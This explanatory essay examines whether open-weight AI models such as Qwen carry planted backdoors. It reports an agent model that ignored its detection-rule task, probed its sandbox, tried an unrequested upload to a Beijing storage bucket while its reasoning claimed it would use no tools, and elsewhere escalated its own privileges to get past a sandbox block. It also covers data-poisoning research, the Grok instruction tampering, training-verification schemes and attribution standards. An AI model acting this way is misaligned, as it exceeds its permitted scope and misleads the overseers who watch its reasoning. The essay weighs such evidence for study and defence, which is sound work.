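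anoni.net had also found no independent replication of Hirundo's measurements. The closest thing to one is the agreement between Hirundo and Booz Allen that Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for some American clients. This is the best reason to take the effect seriously, because the two teams used different tasks and different tests of security. Their figures of 19% and 130% aren't comparable, however, since one is a change in the share of hackable apps and the other is a change in a vulnerability score.

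Replication would be fairly easy. BaxBench and the original and altered models are public, and about 300 apps per client would give an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap. A good study would specify its clients and comparisons in advance, use several tasks, and add contractors from countries such as Britain, Brazil and Russia to test whether the gap appears only for American contractors.

In a May 2025 post about Chinese open models, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model adds backdoors to the code it writes as long as its developer keeps the training data private. Willison (2025) summarized the post.

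## Was the Qwen upload attempt of October 2026 a backdoor?

The upload attempt was probably not a backdoor, although nobody outside Alibaba can rule it out. When asked to write a security rule, one of the company's open-weight models tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing. This looks more like a classic backdoor than weak code does, because on an ordinary computer the data would have gone to Alibaba's own cloud. But the string was worthless, and the destination kept changing when other researchers replayed the moment just before the upload.

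### A test string for Beijing

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published the first account, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, on October 26, 2026. Its staff had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba had released the weights in August, and users had downloaded them more than three million times by late October, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

The test came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule to detect when someone uses curl, a common file-transfer program, to download a malicious script and then runs it. The model could run commands only in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection.

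Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload the test string to a bucket, a storage space that customers rent from a cloud company, at an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the connection. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the attempted upload didn't include the list of files or the network settings.

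The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange with the user that never took place.

Cohere put the rate of this behavior at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. If that figure rests on a single event in about 100,000 calls, the true rate could be more than five times higher, or far lower. A rerun of the same task produced a normal detection rule. A behavior this rare would be very unlikely to recur in one rerun, whatever its cause, but the result suggests that the task does not reliably trigger it. Triggers that researchers plant in experiments often work nearly every time.

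Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) repeated Cohere's estimate that a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week would see up to 100 such attempts. The estimate assumes that ordinary work provokes the behavior as often as Cohere's tests did, which is doubtful because the one published attempt came during a task about file transfers. Cohere said it could not determine whether the behavior was deliberate or a leftover from training.

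### Finishing a command that someone else began

Cohere used prefilling to find out what had set off the upload. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including text inserted by a researcher. Cohere gave the model the start of its own record from the incident and part of a network command, then collected hundreds of completions at each step.

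*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of completions, the model used an internal address from which servers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to obtain credentials, though it said the behavior didn't prove intent. The address doesn't belong to any particular company and appears in much public writing about cloud security, so the model could easily have learned it there.

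Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's list of suspicious hosts rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common suspicious host was an Alibaba file service.

Most of the second increase follows from the first, because a command that includes an option for saving a download needs an address to download from. If both percentages are shares of all completions, about one in eight completions with an address had a suspicious host before the change, and one in four did afterward. That proportion doubled, while the number of completions with any address grew 23-fold.

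The chance that a model makes a suspicious request on its own is the product of two probabilities:

P(suspicious request) = P(network command) × P(suspicious address | network command)

Prefilling supplies the network command, so it can only measure the last term, which is how often the model completes that command with a suspicious address. Cohere estimates the whole product at less than one in 100,000. A model could complete a quarter of such commands with a suspicious address and still almost never start one on its own.

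In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in the machine's memory without administrator rights. When the sandbox blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights within a private area. This is good evidence that the model tries to get around restrictions, but it is unrelated to sending data to China.

### What the critics objected to

Franzen collected reactions from many developers who thought Cohere had made too much of the incident. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the upload was a training artifact and noted that a model given a task about curl had, in a rare instance, used curl. One person who writes detection rules for a living argued that it is normal to run a harmless version of an activity to see what it looks like before checking whether the rule catches it. Another commentator suggested that the model had simulated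 the activity to inspect the logs, which he considered potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious.

This would explain why the model sent a test string, but it explains the rest of its behavior less well. The rule was supposed to catch downloads followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload. Antipov (2026), in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*, notes that writing the rule required neither inspecting the machine nor going online. An agent that wanted to test a transfer could have sent the string to another folder on the same computer.

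Other objections concerned the evidence. When developers asked for more, Cohere released a record of the incident and a script on Hugging Face. According to Cornelißen, there was only one such record, and it ended before the result of the upload command. The script has the model continue the text from just before the address, a technique called prefilling, and executes nothing. Critics therefore suspected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior it was looking for. Cohere replied that the original attempt had occurred without prefilling. That is true, but it doesn't make the later percentages more informative about normal use.

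The 64 addresses that the model generated in Cohere's material included Amazon and Microsoft hosts, as well as placeholders. Companies of all kinds rent storage from these providers, and their addresses appear throughout public code. The same is presumably true of Alibaba Cloud in code from China, so an Alibaba Cloud address could belong to any of its customers. Several critics asked whether anyone would suspect an American model of spying because it tried to upload something to Amazon's storage service.

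A comparison with other models could have shown whether the mix of hosts was specific to Qwen, but Cohere published none. Franzen lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi and Cohere's own models among those without equivalent results. If Llama completed the same command with a similar mix of hosts, the mix would provide no evidence about Alibaba. Cohere may not have had time to make a comparison. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the incident began on a Friday, and Cohere published its findings the following Monday.

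The bucket may never have existed. VentureBeat, which published Franzen's article, sent a harmless request to the address and got a reply that there was no such bucket. It could still have existed during the test, since an owner could have deleted it after the article was published. An upload to a missing bucket would still reach Alibaba's servers, as Cohere warned, but there would be nowhere to store it.

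### Sixty-four replays

Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published its own experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers gave the model the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. These completions are separate from the 64 addresses in Cohere's material. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine.

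The 64 completions included 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times (about 20%). A backdoor built to steal data would normally send it to an address its owner controls. If the model had learned one such address, the replays should have produced it repeatedly, because any trigger in the recorded text was still there. The replays are therefore good evidence against a backdoor with a fixed destination.

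They are weaker evidence against a backdoor that only makes the model upload something and leaves the address to chance. The thief would then have little hope of receiving the data. Alibaba could in principle watch for uploads to nonexistent buckets on its own cloud, but it would miss the uploads that went to invalid or local addresses.

Check Point also restarted the model from an earlier point and swapped the order in which the record checked for two transfer programs. This changed how often the model wrote a network command with curl. The result is consistent with a model continuing familiar-looking text, but planted behaviors can also be sensitive to small changes in wording.

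Check Point found that the upload destination varied, which casts doubt on the idea that the model had a set place to send data. The company acknowledged that both experiments began after the model had started using a tool, so the results can't establish how often it would attempt an upload if it began the task afresh. Wes concludes that the published evidence supports the claim of an unsafe upload attempt but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends not giving the model broad autonomy in the meantime.

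### A habit from practice

The leading innocent explanation is that the model learned the behavior during reinforcement learning. To train a model as an agent, a company rewards it for completing tasks in thousands of simulated computer environments. Сизов explains that if these environments regularly stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to store files there by default. Alibaba would have had an ordinary reason to use its own cloud, and nobody would have had to intend for the model to do the same.

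Cohere itself raised a similar possibility. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) quotes him saying it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation". His comments are somewhat more credible because Cohere would benefit commercially from a more sinister explanation. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model that wrote code pointing to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

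Several details fit this account. The model looked for transfer programs, sent a placeholder and, according to Constantin, then checked whether the upload had worked. An exercise in moving files might well reward those steps in that order. The nonexistent earlier exchange could also be a fragment of such an exercise, but that is a guess. OpenAI's goblins are a documented example of a rewarded habit spreading beyond the setting where the model learned it.

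Check Point's replays are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. If the model had used one particular bucket thousands of times in training, it should have memorized the name and repeated it. The replays fit better with a more general tendency, such as making up plausible storage addresses, learned from many environments or from public code. In that case the model may have invented the bucket in Beijing, which would also explain why VentureBeat couldn't find it.

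The explanation's main weakness is that outsiders haven't seen Alibaba's training environments. In mid-November, *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) still described any account of the cause as a guess.

### Cohere's interest and Alibaba's silence

Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers and sells "sovereign AI" to governments that don't want to depend on foreign suppliers. Its post promoted its auditable models. The test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned acquisition of the security company AISLE. A week after the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, Cohere also called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on their own computers.

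This matters little for the completions, which anyone can repeat by downloading the weights, but more for what only Cohere can know, such as how many calls it examined and what else it saw. Cohere's public statements also varied in strength. Another co-founder, Nick Frosst, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which is a broad claim to base on one published attempt by one model.

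Reuters couldn't reach Alibaba, but it had tried outside business hours. By October 27, VentureBeat and The Register had also received no answer, according to Cornelißen. A company that had just learned of a one-in-100,000 behavior might reasonably need more than a day to investigate it.

### Signs of a deliberate backdoor

In the software cases, investigators inferred intent from disguises, access reserved for one party, irregular changes, and people's conduct and documents. The closest thing to a disguise here is the statement that the model would not use any tools. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed the upload, which is why Cohere warned that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary." But the command was visible and its address named Alibaba Cloud, whereas Juniper's intruders had made their password look like part of the surrounding program. The statement about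 tools also came with an imaginary conversation, which suggests confusion more than concealment.

The clumsiness of the upload attempt is only weak evidence that it was an accident. A competent spy might not send stolen data to Beijing so openly, but Dual EC had also seemed too obvious to be sabotage.

Nothing published so far shows access reserved for one party. Nobody has identified a secret trigger like the one in XZ Utils, or a party who could have collected the data. The attempt involved only a test string, which was not worth collecting. It could have been a trial run before a real theft, but the published record ends too early to show what the model would have done if the upload had succeeded.

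Outsiders can't check the evidence from records and people at all, because they have no log of changes to the model's training, no list of its practice environments and no messages between the engineers who built those environments. If someone had made an unapproved change to Qwen's training, like the one made to Linux in 2003, no outsider could see it.

Bot Mutiny reports that one initial skeptic reviewed Cohere's material and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent. This is a fair reading of what Cohere released.

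### What evidence would decide it?

Some of the uncertainty is avoidable, because the weights are public. If the tokens Cohere released cover the whole record, anyone can calculate how likely the model was to write each one, given the tokens before it. The probability of everything the model wrote is the product

P(record) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and the smallest factors mark the points where it departed from its usual behavior. Suppose the imaginary exchange was very unlikely, but the upload was a fairly likely continuation once that text was there. The model would then have lost track of its task and carried on with a different one. If the upload was itself the improbable step, the imaginary exchange would explain much less. This method avoids waiting for a rare event to recur, though it only covers the route that the model took on that occasion.

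Researchers could also place fake passwords and customer files in the sandbox. A model trained to steal data should send these more often than a placeholder, whereas one repeating a file-transfer exercise would probably keep sending test strings. Researchers would need to restart the model from the point just before it chose what to send, because waiting for spontaneous uploads would take hundreds of thousands of runs. If the model favored the passwords and customer files, that would not prove intent, but it would be much harder to explain as a leftover from file-transfer practice.

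The missing comparison would take little work. Researchers could give the same partial record to older Qwen models and to open models from other companies, including one that runs a large cloud business, such as Google. If Google's Gemma favored Google's storage, the practice-environment explanation would gain a lot of support. If only Qwen3.8-Flash-Next favored its maker's cloud, investigators would want to know what had changed in its training.

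Alibaba could provide stronger evidence than any of these tests. It could search its practice environments and training text for the bucket's name and for uploads of similar test strings. Finding them in routine exercises would nearly settle the matter in its favor, if an independent party confirmed that the files were genuine and older than the incident. Alibaba Cloud should also know who, if anyone, had rented the bucket before October 26. An ordinary customer or no owner would fit an accident, but an account connected to the Qwen team would not show whether the bucket was meant for training or for collecting data.

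## Who could have planted a behavior, and what records would show it?

The developer holds most of the records that would show who planted a behavior, and is usually one of the suspects. At least five kinds of people could plant one: the company's leaders, an employee acting alone, a stranger who puts text on the web for the company to collect, a contractor who supplies training examples, and someone who alters the finished weights and republishes them. Matsuoka considers the original developer unusually capable because it controls the training, the saved versions, the tests and the provenance records. But any of the other four could act without the leaders' knowledge.

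| Suspect | Record that would incriminate them | Record that would help to clear them | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | An order, or their approval of data or a scoring rule aimed at the behavior | A complete archive without such an order, kept by someone they don't control | The company |
| One employee | An unapproved change made from the employee's account | Logs showing that the account never touched the relevant data or code | The company |
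| Someone who poisoned public data | Text that teaches the behavior, traced to pages they wrote | Training data without such text | The developer, web archives and website owners |
| A data contractor | Examples that teach the behavior, all from that contractor | The developer's written request for those examples | The developer and the contractor |
| Someone who reposted the weights | A file that differs from the developer's and a behavior that the original lacks | The same behavior in the developer's original | Anyone who has both files |

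### Ruling out a reposted file

Only the last suspect in the table is easy for outsiders to investigate. A buyer can start by calculating the downloaded file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. Changing even one of the billions of weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash.

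As Tanveer notes, this check is only as reliable as the source of the published hash, because a saboteur can post an altered model together with its own correct hash. A digital signature helps because the developer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It also makes it harder for a developer to blame a reposter later.

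Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the model was trained. If a developer signs a model trained on poisoned data, the signature is still valid. The XZ Utils backdoor came from a trusted maintainer, so that maintainer's signature would not have protected anyone.

A hash that differs from the developer's original isn't proof of tampering, since people often compress or convert models for good reasons. The investigator should test the original for the same behavior. If the original shows it too, the reposter didn't introduce it, and the investigator should look at the training next.

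### Two hundred and fifty documents

A stranger with no access to the company can influence training by getting text into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text this would take. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

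At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not, even though the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. This contradicts the assumption in earlier studies that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

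The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. In one, the team taught a model to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

However, gibberish is a simple behavior and easy to notice. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviors such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The researchers also didn't test whether the gibberish would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the language experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. So the study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model like Qwen3-Coder write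 weak code for defense contractors.

Later work has partly filled this gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, a far larger share than in the earlier work, and then trained the models to act as agents using only clean data. A harmful action survived all the later stages in models of up to 4 billion weights, and the effect was stronger in the larger ones. But the action was always the same command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether subtle flaws tailored to each program would survive as well.

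In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how a stranger's text might get into training data. They simulated comments on ordinary web pages and estimated that the added text would reach the final training data for about 0.13% of pages. Even a share this small can matter, since Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection. They also taught small models to favor one company over a competitor. Clean fine-tuning removed more of this preference in larger models, the opposite of what Hu's team found. The two results could both be right, because Graf's team planted a mild preference and Hu's team planted a fixed command.

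An investigator who finds that a behavior was planted can't conclude from that alone that the developer planted it. A company can train and sign a model without knowing that a stranger has added a behavior to it. The same research also makes a guilty developer more believable when it blames poisoned web pages.

### Tracing a document to its author

If a stranger poisoned the data, the evidence should still exist. Anthropic points out that the attacker has to choose the documents first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterward. This only works if the developer kept the data and a log of where each document came from, when the developer collected it, and when the model trained on it.

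Such a log would also help investigators check the excuse that the text came from the web. Text that did may survive in a public archive such as Common Crawl, in a copy older than the model. If the text exists only in the developer's files, it is more likely that an insider planted it, although web pages do disappear. Finding the page doesn't identify who wrote the text. If it was a comment, the website owner's account records might be the only link to a person.

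Saved intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, help show when a behavior appeared. Suppose a developer kept 800 of them. It could test the middle one, discard the half in which nothing changed, and repeat. After about ten tests, it would have two neighboring checkpoints, one without the behavior and one with it, and could read what the model had trained on in between.

That text might contain only a few of the poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a model produced the gibberish only after it had seen roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, spread throughout training. Still, one clear example would be enough to start searching for others.

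Investigators can also blame the wrong suspect if they go by when the behavior appeared. In the models that Hu's team poisoned, the harmful action was rare after pretraining and became common only after clean fine-tuning taught them to work as assistants. An investigator who relied on checkpoints alone would have blamed the fine-tuning data, and perhaps the contractor who supplied it. Training a comparison model without the suspect documents guards against this mistake. When Hu's team did this, the comparison models never performed the harmful action.

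Souly and colleagues mention that an adversary could infiltrate contractors, but add that the feasibility of this route is less well studied. The useful records would be the developer's written request, the name or number of the worker who wrote each example, and any quality-check results. If one worker wrote weak code for every imaginary client, that worker was probably just bad at security. If the code was weak only when the client was a defense contractor, and one worker wrote all those examples, sabotage would be a serious possibility. If dozens of unconnected workers made the same distinction, the investigator should look at the instructions they received.

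### Employees and the people above them

Staff at an AI company constantly change its training code, datasets and scoring rules, and a careful company requires a second person to approve each change. An employee acting alone would have to avoid or mislead that person. A missing approval is therefore evidence against an individual, as it was in the Linux case of 2003. If the change was approved, at least one colleague saw it but may not have understood what it would do.

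The name in a log isn't conclusive evidence of who made a change, because an intruder can use someone else's name, as happened in the Linux case. Investigators would also want to know where the login came from, whether anyone else could use the account, and whether the change fitted the named person's other work.

An employee with enough access might rewrite the log. A company can make this harder by including in each entry a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry changes every later hash. If someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash, even the company's leaders can't revise the earlier entries without detection. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a training ledger and acknowledges that it shows that the recorded evidence is intact, but not that the training ran as recorded. An entry that was false when it was first written would still pass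 the hash check.

A company's leaders are the hardest suspects to clear. Finding no order to plant the behavior proves little, because leaders decide which records the company keeps and who may see them. Google could trace its accidental penalty because it had the training records, but it also decided how much of them to publish.

### The change to Grok's instructions

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

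Within two days, xAI reported that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the standing instructions that Grok receives with each request. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes. The company promised additional checks, and IT-Online reports that it also promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could review every change.

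xAI didn't publish the altered wording or name the person who made the unauthorized change to Grok. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company didn't say what happened to the personnel involved.

This was still an unusually full admission. xAI accepted that the behavior was real, identified the cause and conceded that a person had made the change on purpose. By calling the change "unauthorized," xAI denied only that the company had approved it. Whoever wrote the instruction may not have wanted Grok to raise the subject with baseball fans, since a model can apply an instruction far more widely than its author expects. If so, an accidental side effect exposed the planted behavior.

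Outsiders could check part of this account, because Grok's public replies showed what it had written and when the problem began and ended. A sudden start and stop fits a change of instructions, though a company can also switch quickly between two sets of weights. But outsiders couldn't see the instructions in force that morning, the log of changes or the approval system. Asking Grok couldn't replace seeing these, because a model's answer about its own instructions can be made up.

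Publishing the instructions on GitHub helps with later disputes because readers can see what xAI says it is using and when the published text changed. But they can't confirm that the same text is running on xAI's servers.

The claim that an individual had acted without approval therefore rested on xAI's word. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change to the instructions for an incident in February. Two such incidents in three months could mean that the company's controls were weak, which would make a lone employee more plausible, or that the explanation was convenient for the company. When Grok then questioned the Holocaust's death toll, The Decoder noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the May 14 change was responsible.

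xAI may have disclosed little, but it could find the cause quickly because instructions are ordinary text. An engineer can compare yesterday's version with today's, read the new sentence, see whose account added it, and remove it. If the strange replies then stop, that is good evidence that the sentence caused them. Weights contain no such sentence to read or remove. An engineer can restore older weights, but this also undoes everything else the model has learned since, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

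### Why outsiders can't simply repeat the training

Outsiders would depend less on a developer's word if they could repeat a model's training and get the same model. Software developers do something similar with reproducible builds, in which several people independently build a program from its published source code and compare hashes. If their hashes match the developer's, the program came from that source code. A program built from XZ's public repository would not have matched the backdoored one, because part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases.

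The closest thing to a model's source code is its training data, training program and settings. Yet someone who has all three will usually end up with different weights, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The result depends on where it starts:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101

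The chips that train models split long sums into many parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, which can change the result. *OPEN-1B* lists other causes of differences between runs, including chips that produce different random numbers from the same starting value and software that changes the order of the data when the number of machines changes. These differences start out tiny, but training magnifies them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

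If a repeated training run doesn't match the original, the cause could be a hidden batch of poisoned examples or a different type of chip. Comparing behavior instead of weights doesn't solve the problem, because accidental triggers can appear in one run and not in the next.

A developer can repeat a training run exactly if it plans for this. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. If that is right, DeepSeek could rerun any stretch of the training on the same kind of machines and get identical weights, provided it kept the data and the checkpoints. Outsiders would need the same data and checkpoints, and might still get different results on different chips.

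The company Gensyn designed Open-1B to remove that last obstacle. Its software makes different kinds of chips round the same way and add in the same order. Gensyn published the pretraining data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can rerun one of the 80,957 steps on a home computer and check that the result matches the published hash exactly. No one person could feasibly repeat them all, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

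This made training about five times slower than with ordinary software, and Gensyn could train on only a tenth of the text that a comparable open model had used, so Open-1B scores lower on most tests. The model has only 1.6 billion weights, and the audit covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Proofs of training in 2026

Other researchers want developers to be able to prove how they trained a model without publishing everything. In the oldest method, proof-of-learning, the developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns some of the intervals. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later work showed a dishonest developer can produce a false log that passes, with less compute than honest training requires.

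Zero-knowledge proofs, which are much stricter, let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can cover every weight update, and that fine-tuning is the natural place to start because developers can train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model fixed. Proofs of fine-tuning would be useful in disputes over narrow behaviors. But *OVIG* (2026) still describes zero-knowledge proofs as too resource-intensive and difficult for ordinary training of large models.

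A cheaper compromise appeared in September 2026. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have a program run alongside the training and write a signed record of each update, including a compact fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data. The program also repeats a random sample of the updates. If it repeats each update with probability q, and k of them are dishonest, the chance of catching at least one is

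1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With a 1% sample, the chance of detection would be 92% for 250 dishonest updates but only about 10% for ten. In tests at that rate, the system caught nearly all the data substitutions large enough to count as meaningful poisoning. It slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%.

The record could show whether a particular document was in the training data while keeping the rest of the data private. Its weakness is that the developer owns the computer that produces it. The fast version relies on a deliberately obscured program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't imitate or modify. That assumption may be fair for a researcher who wants to look good on a leaderboard, but it is less safe when the suspect is a large company or a government.

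*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another option, in which the developer gives the full record of a training run to a data center that both sides trust, and the data center reruns parts of it. The paper also suggests that chips could occasionally save signed snapshots of the weights, which it rates as moderately feasible within one to five years.

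Even a perfect proof would show only that certain weights came from certain data by certain steps. It would expose a developer who secretly added examples, but it would not flag 250 poisoned web pages in the declared data or harmful examples that the company's leaders had openly included. Someone would still have to read the data and find out who put it there.

Open-1B and Training Witnesses both appeared after the release of the Qwen and DeepSeek models now under suspicion. Alibaba would have to retrain its Qwen models to produce a similar record. If it kept the original checkpoints and logs, it could still let a trusted outsider rerun parts of the original training and search the data.

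## How strong must the evidence be before anyone is accused?

Before anyone is accused, the evidence should make it much more likely that the behavior was planted than that it arose by accident. Proving that the behavior is real isn't enough, because accidental behavior would be just as real. Intelligence agencies, scholars of computer intrusions and courts have had to decide how sure to be before blaming someone, and their rules apply to AI models with some adjustment.

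### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies have to express uncertainty in set terms. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. An analyst who states a probability in words has to choose from one of two sets:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
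|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst could judge it very unlikely that a developer planted a behavior but have low confidence in that judgment because nobody outside the company has seen the training records. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. But it doesn't define "high" or "low" confidence, so two agencies could use the same word for different amounts of evidence.

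Congress demanded rules like these after an intelligence failure on Iraq. The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons stated levels of confidence without explaining what they meant, according to the National Intelligence University. The 2003 invasion followed, and searchers never found the weapons. A 2004 law then required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

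Several other parts of the directive would improve public reports about AI models. Analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternative explanations, and identify what evidence would change their minds. In the case of Qwen3-Coder, the number of hackable apps is information, while the claims that the model's political training caused the difference and that someone wanted it are judgments. Analysts must also not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so "nobody can know" would be a poor answer to whether Alibaba planted the behavior. An analyst could call planting unlikely, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low.

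### From the code to the culprit

Directive 203 covers how analysts word and support a judgment, but not how to trace an attack to someone. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how investigators do this for computer intrusions and divides the work into three levels: technical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because investigators can answer technical questions from log files and code but can rarely determine motives that way.

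Behavioral tests and weight inspection of a suspect model belong to the technical level. The operational questions are which stage of training produced the behavior and who had access to that stage. The strategic question is whether someone ordered it. Nearly everything published about the Chinese models is technical, yet politicians and headline writers have drawn strategic conclusions from it.

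Investigators reach the higher levels by using more kinds of sources, which intelligence officers call a wider aperture. In 1998 US officials discovered that intruders had been taking data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators of the campaign, known as Moonlight Maze, started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, reports from human sources, and old aerial images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They could attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after this wider search.

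Private investigators can sometimes do the same. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher used website registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. A folder named "office" in Chen's photo albums contained pictures of military hats and of a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The malicious code could not have established this connection, and a model's weights are unlikely to establish a similar one. A company that tests a downloaded model can't intercept the developer's phone calls, so Rid and Buchanan would expect the best attributions to come from governments.

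After a network break-in, there is usually no doubt that someone did something wrong, and investigators have to find out who. With a suspicious model, they also have to establish whether there was any wrongdoing. Rid and Buchanan come closest to this problem when they discuss damage that an attacker didn't intend. A small power cut, for example, might be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or a mistake by an intruder who was only looking around.

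They also warn about prejudice, using an invented case. Saudi investigators find that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company and conclude that Iran must have directed them, although the evidence doesn't show it. An American company that finds a flaw in a Chinese model could easily draw a similarly unsupported conclusion.

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree and that governments decide when it is "good enough for action", but they don't set a threshold for blame. Their account describes government practice quite well, but it gives an accused company little protection.

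### What courts require

Courts have thresholds, at least in words. In most civil cases, the side making a claim must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, which in effect means a probability above 50%. Americans call this the preponderance of the evidence and the English call it the balance of probabilities. Many US states require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious civil claims, such as fraud. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges have generally refused to turn this into a percentage, and English judges now usually just tell jurors that they must be sure the defendant is guilty.

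Neither kind of court needs a confession to find intent, because jurors can infer it from circumstances such as a false name or an attempt to hide a change. But courts are uneasy about relying on statistics alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator chosen at random has probably not paid, but it seems wrong to make that person pay damages on this basis alone, since there is no evidence about them in particular. An argument that a developer is probably guilty because of its nationality has the same defect, even if the statistics behind it are sound.

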